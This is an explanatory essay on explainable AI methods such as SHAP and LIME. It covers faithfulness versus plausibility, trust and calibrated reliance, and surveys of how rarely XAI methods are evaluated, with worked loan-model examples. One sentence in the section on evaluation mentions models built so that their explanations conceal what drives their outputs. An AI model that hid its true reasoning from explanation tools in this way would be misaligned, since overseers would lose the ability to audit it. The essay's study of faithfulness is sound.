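# Explanation methods in AI: why their evaluation lags, and whether explanations strengthen trust

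## What explanation methods produce, and the words for judging them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. Explanations are needed because people don't write the rules that a modern model uses to read a scan or score a loan application. A training procedure sets a very large number of numerical parameters to fit past data, and reading those parameters reveals almost nothing about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account people can follow. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as any presentation, in terms people understand, of a model's reasoning, inner workings or outward behaviour.

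The usual justification for these methods is trust: a doctor or loan officer who knows the reasons for an output should be better able to rely on it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) observes that the XAI literature often names trust as a main motive but seldom works out how the methods would produce it. Nauta and colleagues found that researchers have no accepted way to tell a good explanation from a bad one and commonly print a few examples that look reasonable.

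Many methods are post-hoc, meaning they use a separate procedure to explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree.

### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For a loan decision, it might list one number for income and another for debt. For an image, it is usually a saliency map, which is a heat map over the pixels. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "bedroom", where high values on the pixels of the bed suggest that the label is sensitive to the bed. For text, the attribution is shown by highlighting words. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most common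 type, and most of those methods explain one prediction at a time.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told, "With less debt, you would have been approved." This gives the applicant something to act on but doesn't show how much each input affected the decision. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, such as less debt or a higher income, so the method's designer has to choose which one the applicant receives.

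Other methods look for features inside the model, where "feature" now means a pattern in the model's internal activity. One of the oldest, activation maximization, holds a trained image network fixed, picks one internal unit and adjusts an input image until that unit responds as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image and tries to name what the unit detects. Ras and colleagues note that this can help people judge what a model has learned but is not well suited to explaining a single prediction. For language models, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break the model's internal activity into many rarely active features. Someone who finds a feature that is active on passages about unpaid bills might label it "debt", but that label is only their hypothesis about the feature.

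Finally, a model can explain its output in words. A language model that receives a loan file may write "the applicant earns well and owes little, so default is unlikely" and then recommend approval. Such text, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. Written explanations can also come from a separate component that learns from explanations written by people, and this component may have little to do with how the model reached its output.

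### One loan model, three attributions

Suppose a model scores a loan applicant on three inputs: income (A), low debt (B) and years in the job (C). The table gives the score for one applicant when the model has only some of these inputs.

| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 1 |

Methods differ in how they measure each input's contribution to the final score of 1. One method adds each input alone to an empty file, which gives income 0.5, low debt 0.3 and years in the job 0.1. Another starts from the complete file and removes a single input, leaving the others in place. The score falls to 0.8 without income, 0.5 without low debt and 0.7 without years in the job, so their contributions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Income is therefore the most important input under the first method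 and the least important under the second.

This happens because the inputs interact. Adding years in the job makes no difference when the model has already been given income (0.5 with or without them), but it adds 0.5 when the model has already been given low debt.

The Shapley value deals with this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the score. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here, the inputs are the players.

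| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.217 |

In general, for a set F of inputs and a score v(S) when only the inputs in S are present, the Shapley value of input i is

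φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. With three inputs the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two, which gives the averages in the table.

The three methods give three orders of importance: income, debt, job; debt, job, income; and debt, income, job. All three are correct, since the whole table is known and the arithmetic is exact. They differ because people use them to answer different questions: what the score would be if the lender knew only the income, what the lender would lose by not knowing it, or what income's fair share of the total is. An applicant who reads "income: 0.2" and concludes that income hardly matters is wrong, even though the number is correct.

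Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on the Shapley value. They preferred it because, among attributions that give each input one number to add up, only the Shapley value has three properties. The numbers add up to the model's output for the case (local accuracy). An input that is missing from the case gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that input's number does not fall (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also sets out this result. In the loan example, the Shapley values add up to 1 before rounding, as local accuracy requires. The removal figures also add up to 1, but only by coincidence, and the figures for each input alone add up to 0.9.

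The uniqueness result supports using Shapley values only to the extent that the three properties are justified. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing a total among players does not match the proposed uses of the numbers, except in narrow settings where the division has a clear meaning. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an input irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero value while a relevant one gets zero. Those are exact Shapley values, so approximation is not the cause. In practice, approximation adds to the problem, because the number of input sets doubles with every added input, so three inputs make eight sets and thirty make more than a billion.

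The loan table also doesn't show how the missing inputs were removed. Most models can't run with a blank where the income should be, so a method has to simulate the absence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods all simulate removal, but differ in how they do it, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results into an explanation. To remove the applicant's debt, one can set it to zero, draw debts from other applicants at random, draw them only from applicants who resemble this one in the remaining inputs, or train a new model without debt as an input. Each option could give a different table of eight scores before any attribution begins. Covert and colleagues argue that drawing from similar applicants is the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it is hard to compute, and SHAP's own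 software by default draws from applicants whether or not they are similar.

Removing a feature is different from changing it in a counterfactual. If debt is removed from the file, the lender doesn't know about it, whereas a counterfactual supposes that the debt was larger or smaller. The table has no row for an applicant with high debt, so it can't support the statement "with less debt you would have been approved."

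### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is an explanation's correctness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the loan officer receives this note with the score: "Income counted for most, and without it the application would have lost the most points." The note is plausible because a banker would expect it, but it is unfaithful because removing income lowers the score by 0.2, while removing low debt lowers it by 0.5. A note saying that years in the job add nothing to the score from income but 0.5 to the score from low debt would be faithful, though it looks odd.

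In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness because many papers in natural language processing conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination of the two properties.

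They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This seems right for models that nobody understands, but faithfulness can still be tested on models whose builders have fixed the answer in advance, as in the loan table. Nauta and colleagues report a related difficulty. When an explanation looks unreasonable, people can't tell from the explanation alone whether the method is wrong or has accurately described a model that learned something unreasonable.

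Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject the answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. This case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

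Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so for some inputs it will not match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep proving by counterexample that methods are not perfectly faithful. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Answering that requires a measure, and the formal measures in use rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because assessments vary across tasks and models.

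### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Jacovi and Miller make the stake part of the definition. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks a default, and the applicant risks being wrongly refused, so either can trust or distrust the model. Someone who rates a model on a trivial task in an experiment has nothing to lose, and so can neither trust nor distrust it, whatever they answer on the questionnaire. Trust is also for something specific, which Jacovi and Miller call a contract. For example, a person may trust a model to be accurate without trusting it to treat two groups of applicants alike.

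Trustworthiness is a system's fitness for people to depend on it, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Policy documents often use the word more broadly. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) sorts the requirements of trustworthiness into six groups, including fairness, robustness and accuracy, and transparency and explainability. The narrower sense leaves open whether explanations justify trust. That question is hard to ask in the broader sense, because adding an explanation helps meet a requirement of trustworthiness almost by definition.

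People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust doesn't change, something else caused it. Their example is a polished interface, which a well-funded product may have along with a good model. A user whose trust comes from the interface will keep trusting the product when the model fails. An explanation could also create trust that doesn't depend on how well the model works.

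Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on their attitudes. For example, someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore separates trust from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction. Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

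Measuring calibrated reliance requires knowing both how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. Under one condition, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. Under another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. These rates imply that the share of appropriate responses rose from about 62% to about 67%. It rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad.

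Agreement is also misleading because a person can agree with a model without relying on it, as when a loan officer has already decided to approve a loan before seeing a favourable score. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide before they saw the AI's advice. This lets researchers count the informative cases, in which the person and the AI initially disagreed and the person then either changed their decision or kept it.

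### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, a scheme that most later writing uses. One level, which they call application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the loan model, working loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanations, and researchers would compare the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, the help that the same users get from explanations written by people. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test the system in its intended use.

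Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Lay participants might see the loan attribution and try to predict the model's score, or work out what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. They might also pick the better of two explanations, though this measures little more than plausibility.

Functionally-grounded evaluation measures explanations without human participants, using a formal proxy for quality, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to something people can use. They left open which proxies suit which applications.

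Their scheme concerns how well people can understand and use an explanation, but later authors have extended it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the functionally-grounded level as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model, which is faithfulness. Counting an explanation's inputs and testing its faithfulness can both be done without people, but the two can give different results. An explanation that mentions only income can be brief and wrong about the model. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right about the highlighted commas, tests at the top level of the scheme can also miss an unfaithful explanation, because loan officers might make fewer errors with one that misdescribes how the model reached its score.

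## The view that explanations give people grounds for trust

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made an influential early case for this view in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. They argued that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that accuracy on test data is not enough reason to trust one, because the cases it is used on often differ from the test data. They wanted people to also look at the reasons for individual predictions. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. A doctor can compare these with what she knows about flu and decide whether to accept the prediction.

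Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. One explanation may be enough to decide whether to act on a prediction, but judging the whole model takes several. They therefore include a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases covering the features that matter most often.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME works by feeding inputs to a model and reading the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to a given case.

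LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of neighbouring pixels in an image. It makes many altered copies of the input with random parts missing and runs the model on each copy. Then it fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and counts the copies that resemble the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

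ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], with L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

where x is the original input, f is the model and g is a candidate simple model. Each z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts it still has, and πₓ(z) is its closeness to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

The loan model has only three inputs, so we can fit the sum to all eight rows of its table. If every row counts equally, the weights are 0.425 for low debt, 0.375 for income and 0.225 for years in the job. If we favour close rows so strongly that only the complete file and the files with one input missing count, the weights are 0.5 for low debt, 0.3 for years in the job and 0.2 for income. Income falls from second place to last, although the model hasn't changed. Whoever runs LIME has to choose how wide the neighbourhood is, and that choice can change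 the explanation.

The weighted sum can also fit the model poorly. With equal counting, it predicts 0.625 for an applicant with low debt and years in the job but no income on file, while the model's actual score is 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest showing the user an estimate of the fit along with the explanation.

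### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice that a model is bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

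The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

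| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the flawed classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The large rise in the number of students who mentioned the snow suggests that they learned something true about the classifier. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, so the second look may have caused some of the change. The sample was also small, as Ribeiro and colleagues say. Sample size is a wider problem in the field. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of explanations from 2012 to 2022 and found that 194 gave no reason for their sample size.

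A more basic limitation is that every student judged a bad classifier. Explanations that made people suspicious of all models would have produced the same fall in trust. To find out whether explanations help people match their trust to a model's quality, researchers need to show people a good model too.

Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first learned from the original posts, including header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples and almost always in those about atheism. The second learned from a cleaned version of the posts. The first classifier was more accurate on the usual test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Lay participants who saw explanations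 from both classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. However, they were also good at this with explanations from a much simpler method, and the experiment had no group that saw the posts without explanations.

### From understanding to trust

In August 2016, the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme on explainable AI to help users understand and "appropriately trust" AI systems. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, credit the announcement with making the phrase "appropriate trust" common among researchers. They write that earlier work on explanations mostly tried to persuade people to accept a system's recommendations. If the aim is appropriate trust, an explanation that makes people trust a bad system less counts as a success.

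The argument behind this aim has three steps:

1. An explanation gives a person an understanding of why the model produced its output.
2. Someone who understands the model's reasons, and knows the subject, can recognise bad reasons, such as treating snow as a sign of a wolf.
3. Someone who can recognise bad reasons will trust the model less when it relies on them and more when it doesn't, so trust comes to follow merit.

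Ribeiro and colleagues state that an explanation gives understanding only if it is faithful and the person can follow it. To recognise bad reasons, the person also needs sound prior knowledge of the subject, which no explanation method supplies. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg make this explicit in their account of what they call intrinsic trust, or trust based on how a model reasons. People gain it only when they understand the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches their idea of good reasoning. A layperson might follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether its rules are good.

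Because the argument depends on prior knowledge, it works best for mistakes that people would recognise. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. But if a model has found a real sign of disease that doctors don't know about, a faithful explanation may make the model look unreasonable. Conversely, a model that uses familiar signs but weighs them badly may look reasonable.

When the steps hold, they produce warranted trust, meaning trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Suppose developers replace the snow classifier with one that relies on the animals. LIME's highlighted patches should move from the background to the animal, and people's trust should rise because the model has improved. If the highlighting looked the same for both classifiers, it couldn't cause a warranted change in trust. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted distrust the same way, as distrust caused by the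 system's inability to do what people need from it.

They also describe how a system's behaviour can warrant trust. People trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses without following her reasoning, and a model can earn trust through good results on realistic tests. According to the abstract of a 2025 University of Sydney talk, *Trust, Explainability and AI*, people commonly claim that explainability is necessary for trust in AI. If a good record can warrant trust, that claim is too strong. The three-step argument doesn't depend on it, because its conclusion is only that explanations are one way to warrant trust.

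### Three meanings of "explanations strengthen trust"

The claim that explanations give people grounds for trust can mean that people feel more trust after seeing an explanation, that their trust comes to match the system's reliability, or that developers use explanations to find faults and build a more trustworthy system. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Suppose a model gives a loan officer 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, so she responds well in 75 cases. After the lender adds professional-looking explanations, she follows 68 of the right ones but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones. She trusts the model more but responds well in only 70 cases. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) points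 out that a method can create high trust but lower appropriate trust, which it defines as how well a user can tell correct predictions from wrong ones and act on the difference.

Under this definition, matching the overall level of trust to the model's accuracy is not enough. If an officer followed 70 of 100 recommendations, picked at random, her level of trust would match the model's 70% accuracy. On average, though, she would follow 49 right recommendations and 21 wrong ones, and would respond well in only 58 cases.

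In an example from the LIME paper, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues write that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier even when its top answer is wrong, because the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. That may be fair as a judgement of the whole network, since the two kinds of guitar have similar fretboards. But someone deciding whether to accept this label would be worse off if the explanation made them more likely to accept it.

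Matching trust to reliability will often mean lowering trust. A good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less, as the snow explanations apparently did. Those explanations would count as a failure in a study that treats higher trust as success without checking whether the model is reliable.

Explanations can also help developers when no user sees them. Ribeiro and colleagues asked lay participants to read explanations of the worse religion classifier and mark words that it shouldn't use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and passed it to new participants for two more rounds. Each chain of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of participants' time, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. This is good evidence that explanations can help people repair a model with an obvious fault, but little evidence of what explanations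 would do for a doctor using the repaired model.

### Trust in the model, or in the person using it

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, accept that explanations may be useful to developers but doubt that they give users a reason to trust a model. In their account, trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. Explanations would therefore foster trust only if they justified the belief that the model is trustworthy and that belief led people to monitor it less.

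They think this is implausible for a doctor's trust in a medical AI. The doctor can learn how reliable the model is from tests, which don't require explanations. They argue that it would be a mistake to consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an unexplained one that has succeeded in far more cases, and more varied ones. And when the doctor does use explanations, she uses them to check doubtful outputs, which is a form of monitoring.

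They find it more plausible that explanations support a patient's trust in the doctor and the AI together. Their example is a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. She then looks at a saliency map, sees that the pixels that mattered most are far from the lesion, and decides to follow her own judgement. Patients have more reason to trust AI-assisted diagnoses if doctors don't trust the AI completely and explanations regularly help them catch its errors in this way.

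This disagreement with Ribeiro and colleagues comes partly from the definition of trust. If trust means being willing to depend on a system when something is at stake, a doctor who checks an explanation and then acts on the output does trust the system. But Ferrario and Loi's point about testing doesn't depend on their definition. The example of the religion classifiers partly answers that point. The usual test ranked the worse classifier first because the test posts had the same misleading headers as the training posts, and explanations drew attention to the headers. Even so, measuring how bad the classifier was took a new test on web pages.

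The dermatologist example also depends on the saliency map being faithful. If the model had used the lesion but the map had highlighted the wrong pixels, she would have had a bad reason to reject what was probably the better diagnosis.

### Objections from the evidence on trust

Whether explanations raise trust is an empirical question. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) quote a dozen papers that assert some version of what they call the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis, that explainability is a suitable means of facilitating trust. They report that some experiments support it, but several found no effect of explanations on trust and some found a negative one. In one experiment, too much information eroded trust.

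Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a problem, or the person may be unable to understand or use it. An explanation that reveals a real problem has worked as the three-step argument requires, so a resulting fall in trust doesn't count against the argument. An explanation that people can't use has failed, because it doesn't give them the understanding that the rest of the argument depends on. A study that reports only average trust can't distinguish these cases.

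Kästner and colleagues propose that designers aim for trustworthiness rather than trust, since trust also depends on advertising, past experience and other things that designers barely control. They define trustworthiness more broadly than fitness to be depended on. A system is trustworthy to someone if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. Explanations can provide the justification. In their example, a new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works. Ferrario and Loi could reply that good test results would justify the oncologist's belief just as well. Because Kästner and colleagues include justification in their definition, their claim that explanations promote trustworthiness is, as they say, theoretical rather than empirical.

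Davis and colleagues warn that designers who choose whichever explanation makes people trust a system most may choose one that hides what the system can't do. People would then trust the system more than they would have from using it. The risk is greater when the designer wants people to adopt the product whether or not it works well. Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers measure whether people do a task better with the model and its explanation than with the model alone.

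Defenders of the trust argument can reply that they never wanted maximum trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cites researchers who argue that trust should be grounded in trustworthiness and calibrated to what the system can do. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022), Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues designed explanations for an AI that estimates the calories in a meal. They distinguish eliciting an appropriate amount of trust from promoting trust and suggest, among other things, that the system show low confidence when it can't make a good recommendation.

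This addresses the warning as long as researchers measure appropriate trust by what people do. Löfström and colleagues would have users try to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. That is close to the task performance that Davis and colleagues want to measure, though they would still drop the word "trust" as too ambiguous. A questionnaire about how much people trust the system would not address the warning, because a misleading explanation could raise the score. Löfström and colleagues also examined 15 surveys of evaluation criteria and found no threshold for an acceptable level of appropriate trust, so even the better measure could show that one method is better than another without showing that either is good enough to use.

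## The view that evaluation must come first, and why it has lagged

The argument that explanations give people grounds for trust assumes that the explanations describe the model accurately. Many researchers think people should test that assumption before acting on it. They also think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing explanation methods much faster than it has evaluated them.

### Trust moved back one step

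A post-hoc explanation is the output of an algorithm, just as the model's prediction is. Suppose a loan officer doesn't know whether to trust a credit model, so she runs LIME on it, and LIME lists low debt as the most important factor. If nobody has checked how well LIME describes models like this one, she doesn't know whether to trust the explanation either, so it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the model.

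How much an explanation should reassure the officer depends on how reliably the method exposes bad models, which is unknown without evaluation. Suppose 20 of every 100 credit models rely on the applicant's postcode, which they shouldn't, and the officer's explanation lists only sensible reasons. If tests have shown that the method exposes the postcode in 90% of bad models and raises a false alarm for 5% of good ones, then 2 bad models and 76 good ones will produce sensible-looking explanations. The chance that hers is bad falls from 20% to under 3%. If the method exposes the postcode in only 10% of bad models, with the same false alarm rate, 18 bad models and 76 good ones will look sensible. The chance is then still 19%, even though she might see exactly the same explanation.

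Researchers have built models whose explanations conceal what drives the models' outputs. In *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024) note this weakness in explanation methods that work by altering the input.

Testing an explanation method such as LIME is worthwhile even though the test could be faulty, and so could a test of that test. Tests of accuracy have the same problem, and people don't usually conclude that measuring accuracy is pointless. A lender checks a credit model against loans whose outcome it already knows. Similarly, researchers can check an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know, without having to trust the explanation. The method may not do as well on other models, but every test in machine learning leaves some uncertainty of that kind.

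The argument also doesn't require every explanation to be faithful. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one output. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted commas would serve that purpose, but someone would still have to show that users make better decisions with them.

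Researchers who want evaluation to come first disagree about whether it should involve people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) regards tests with people as the gold standard. It compares an explanation to a signal, which has communicated nothing until someone receives and understands it. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) calls for the field to rely less on tests without users. Nauta and colleagues, however, quote researchers who would keep people out of the evaluation, because users tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and this penalises methods that describe the model more accurately.

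*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) treats an explanation system as a set of parts, including an algorithm that computes the explanation and a display that presents it. It proposes testing the algorithm mostly without users and the display with them. This seems the best approach, because the argument that explanations strengthen trust depends on the explanation being faithful and on the person understanding it, and neither kind of test can check both.

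### How much evaluation there is

Nauta and colleagues examined how 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 evaluated the explanation methods they introduced. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study. Of the papers with a user study, 23% recruited experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all 312 papers.

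The 58% figure overstates how often researchers tested correctness. Of the roughly 180 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property. That property was often what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, or agreement with what people already believe, which measures plausibility rather than correctness.

Evaluation showed signs of improvement. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while user studies stayed at around 20%. The number of papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one rose from 1 in 2017 to 29 in 2020.

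More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

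These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A sample that small is compatible with an error rate from about 4% to 30%, which could substantially change a figure as small as 11%. The language model also recorded what papers claimed to do, not how well they did it. About half of the 617 papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, so the 44% without a claimed faithfulness test are not all papers on unchecked post-hoc methods.

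Suh and colleagues arrived at a far lower figure. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had a term for human evaluation in the title or abstract. They read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, the figure their title is based on.

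| Review | Papers counted | How the researchers looked for human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from twelve conferences | Read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, from three conferences | Had a language model answer a question about each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms, from a database | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |

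The low figure comes largely from the search. A paper could count as having a human evaluation only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". The list did not include "study", and nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so a paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 40 doctors" and used none of the listed phrases would have counted as having no human evaluation. The denominator also differs, because it includes any paper with the right words, even scientific work that uses explanations to make discoveries and doesn't need a user study.

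The 0.7% figure is a minimum, and the true share is probably several times higher. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. Peters and Carman had already collected 220 up to July 2022. Suh and colleagues point out that the share would still be only 7% if their search had missed nine of every ten human studies, which is a fair defence of their conclusion but not of "fewer than 1%".

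The gap between 22% and 11% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer, because Nauta and colleagues included conferences on data mining, the web and language, while the 617 papers all come from general machine learning conferences. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about a smaller set of papers from two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, close to 20% of the papers at each had user studies.

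### The quality of the studies that exist

A count of user studies does not separate careful experiments from careless ones. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human study, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some used two or three experts, and many recruited students in place of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

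Pičulin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their 607 papers. Most of the user studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to the real ones. Most also did not compare their explanations with a baseline or placebo explanations.

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model, such as a heat map drawn at random. If participants trust the system as much with the placebo as with the real explanation, the content of the real one had no effect on their trust. Without that comparison, a study can't distinguish people who learned something about the model from people who liked seeing a heat map. Sokol and Vogt warn that an explanation can persuade users that they understand a system when they don't, so asking them whether they understand can't replace the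 comparison.

They also describe the results of user studies as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and blame this partly on researchers who reuse questionable designs or improvise new ones. Some of the inconsistency may be real, because an explanation that helps one person with one task may not help a different person or with a different task. If studies don't describe the task and the participants well, readers can't tell whether a difference in results is real or comes from a badly run experiment.

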